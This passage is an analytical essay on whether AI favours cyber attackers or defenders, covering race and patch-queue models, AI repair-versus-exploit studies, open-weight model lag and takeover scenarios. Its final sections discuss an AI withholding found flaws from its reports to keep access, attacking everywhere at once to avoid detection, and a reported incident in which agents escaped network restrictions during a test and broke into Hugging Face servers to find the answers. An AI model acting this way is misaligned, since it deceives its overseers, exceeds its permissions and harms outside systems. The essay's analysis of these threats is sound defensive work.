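Defenders also have to finish their work in time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the race to find each flaw. If both sides search at constant rates, the chance that the defender finds a flaw first is the defender's rate divided by the sum of the two rates. When the rates are equal, each side wins half the time. An attacker that is 10% faster than the defender wins 52% of the races. Against ten independent defenders, each as fast as the attacker, the attacker wins 9%, and doubling its speed raises this to 17%.

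These odds favour the many defenders over the single attacker, but the attacker can still get in. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker has a 9% chance of finding each one first, it will find about nine before the defenders do. It can use each of those until defenders find and patch the same flaw.

Each flaw defenders find then has to wait for a patch. In Cosandal and colleagues' queueing model, the average time from discovery to patch, in months, is 1 divided by the difference between the number of flaws a team can patch each month and the number it receives. If a team can patch 110 flaws a month and receives 100, the average is a tenth of a month, or about three days. If it receives 109, the average is a full month. A defender who scans much more without hiring more people to write patches may therefore leave each known flaw open for longer. Anderson described the same problem in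 2001, joking that Microsoft would start ignoring Brian, the defender in his example, because he sent so many reports.

Cosandal and colleagues also find that if AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, defenders may still end up worse off. In their numerical example, patching keeps up but the discovery of flaws does not, and the expected number of attacks per flaw grows without limit. This part of their model fits criminal campaigns, in which active attackers attract others to the same flaw. It fits a leading AI less well, because it would want to keep the flaws it finds secret.

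An attacker can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that defenders can no longer count on having time to update after a flaw becomes known. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran code on a real victim's system in under four hours and broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries. Such an attacker doesn't need to be better than defenders at finding flaws, because the flaws are already public. About a quarter of active iPhones lacked important fixes in March 2026, so a similar attack on phones would have had many targets.

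### Can AI repair as well as it attacks?

The argument for scanning assumes that defenders repair what they find, but AI systems are often worse at repairing flaws than at exploiting them. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI systems try to both attack and fix the same flaws. The table shows the results for 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the flaw's observable effects, and a repair did if it stopped those effects and the program still built.

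| System | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attacking, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap came mainly from its weaker attacking, since it repaired nearly as many flaws as the newer GPT-5.5 but was much worse at attacking.

The models might have seen those flaws in training, so Heldt and colleagues also built tests around flaws with no published solutions. The models scored higher on repair in two of these five environments and on attack in three. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored the two tasks by different criteria, so these averages are weak evidence about software in general.

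Their follow-up attacks are more worrying for defenders. After a defender's changes had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests. Some of these tests ran while the defender was still partway through a repair, so finished patches may fail less often. Even so, failed repairs could considerably weaken broad scanning. Suppose defenders can expect to find each flaw five times. If one repair in five leaves the flaw open, the share of flaws that survive rises from 0.7% to 1.8%.

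In another experiment, the attacker and defender took turns, and the attacker could read each patch. The defender won only two of the 117 rounds in which it changed the code. But it also lost a round if its patch broke the program, so a loss doesn't necessarily mean the attacker got around the patch. Real attackers can often read patches too, especially for open-source software.

In an earlier experiment, whether defenders outperformed attackers depended on what counted as a successful defence. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests between two teams, each with one agent to attack and one to defend. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had a stronger model. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54% of cases, while attackers broke in 28% of the time. But only 24% of defenders patched a flaw and kept the service running throughout,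 and only 15% also kept the attacker out. By these stricter standards, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant. The contests lasted 15 minutes and used a model that is now old, but software makers also have to fix flaws without breaking their customers' phones.

People at Apple, Google and Mozilla review patches before release. The review should catch many bad patches, but it also slows patching, and an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval.

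### How far behind are the other AIs?

Defenders who can't get the leading companies' best models may have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best models at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

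On 70 short AISI tasks, such as finding or exploiting a single flaw, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In AISI's simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has run fewer of those tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

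The institute also warns that these results don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026. A later test suggests catching up could take longer. The British institute and its American counterpart evaluated Kimi K3, the model that Suiche's agent used on Calif's flaws, on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest stages of an exploit. In Heldt and colleagues' unpublished environments, however, Kimi K3 scored 0.52 out of 1 at attack and its open competitor GLM-5.3 scored 0.59, close to Claude Opus 5 at 0.60. Five environments are too few to establish how far open models trail, but the gap evidently depends on the task.

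A few months' lead can also mean a large difference in capability. The cost per working Linux exploit fell by more than half between OpenAI's July and October models. If progress continues at that pace, an AI half a year ahead may be more than slightly stronger.

Defenders with less capable models can partly make up for this by running them more often. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. A defender could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help only with flaws that the cheaper model sometimes finds.

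Large software makers don't have to rely on open models. Mozilla had Mythos Preview before the public did, and other AI companies may be much less than four months behind the leader. The lag matters most for volunteers and small companies without such access. They may also get the least protection from each month of delay, because they have fewer people to act on what the scans find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. While such an organisation does little searching, better tools on both sides mainly help its attackers.

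### From one phone to a takeover

Some people fear that a leading AI, or the people who control it, could take over by gaining lasting control of a large share of the world's important computer systems. Spyware is an imperfect guide to this risk. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that it only makes sense to compare attack and defence for specific operations with specific goals and adversaries.

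A spyware customer wants the messages of a few people. One exploit chain against one make of phone is enough, and the spyware vendor can replace it when somebody discovers it. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among attackers' advantages that they need only one success and can choose their targets, timing and goals. Someone attempting a takeover would lose much of this freedom. They would have to break into many different systems, including some they didn't choose for their weakness, and keep their access after the defenders responded.

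An attack is harder to keep secret when it hits more devices. If each victim has a 1% chance of noticing, an attacker who hacks ten phones has a 90% chance of going undetected. With 100 phones the chance is 37%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Defenders caught even FORCEDENTRY, which attackers used selectively. An AI might try to get around this problem by attacking everywhere at once, before anyone could respond. It would then have to keep control while people restarted their machines, disconnected them and reinstalled their software.

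Some differences make a takeover easier than this suggests. One exploit chain against a popular phone works on hundreds of millions of devices, and software costs almost nothing to copy. An attacker might also need only a few targets, such as the data centres of competing AI companies. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* warns that a hostile AI could break the entire defence by winning in a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, if that is enough for a takeover. Defenders' AIs also have to obey laws that hostile AIs can break. For example, a defender who knows a stranger's server has a flaw may not be allowed to log in and fix it.

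Unlike spyware customers, the criminals described in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) try thousands of targets and profit even if most attempts fail. They don't need elite AIs, and they can profit from attacking small, badly maintained programs that were never worth an expert's time. Broad scanning may reach such programs last. These programs also matter for a takeover, because they could give an attacker a first foothold in better-defended networks.

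Defenders with access to a good model can also run thousands of copies of it, whereas Apple couldn't copy its best security researcher to check every old image decoder. The attacker can copy its AI as well, but a single leader would have to outspend all the defenders together to match their total searching. Copying helps defenders less if they all use the same model, since the copies would share its blind spots.

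The leading AI's developer may also scan first. If it searches important software with its new model and reports the flaws before anyone can misuse the model, an attacker who later uses the model will have to find flaws it missed. Mozilla's early access to Mythos Preview served a similar purpose. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build AIs that can attack, restrict them to audited test environments and use what they learn to train defensive ones.

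A developer that wants power for itself would have no reason to report the flaws it found. Governments are also tempted to keep flaws secret. Anderson imagined an American intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows and can either protect 250 million Americans by reporting it or spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese by keeping quiet. He thought the agency's staff would get more credit for spying.

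If the AI is the attacker, the developer may not know which flaws it has found. To keep a way in, the AI could leave a few flaws out of its reports, and scans by other companies' models would then be the main check on it. It might also attack before the scan is complete. Heldt and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions during a test, then broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.
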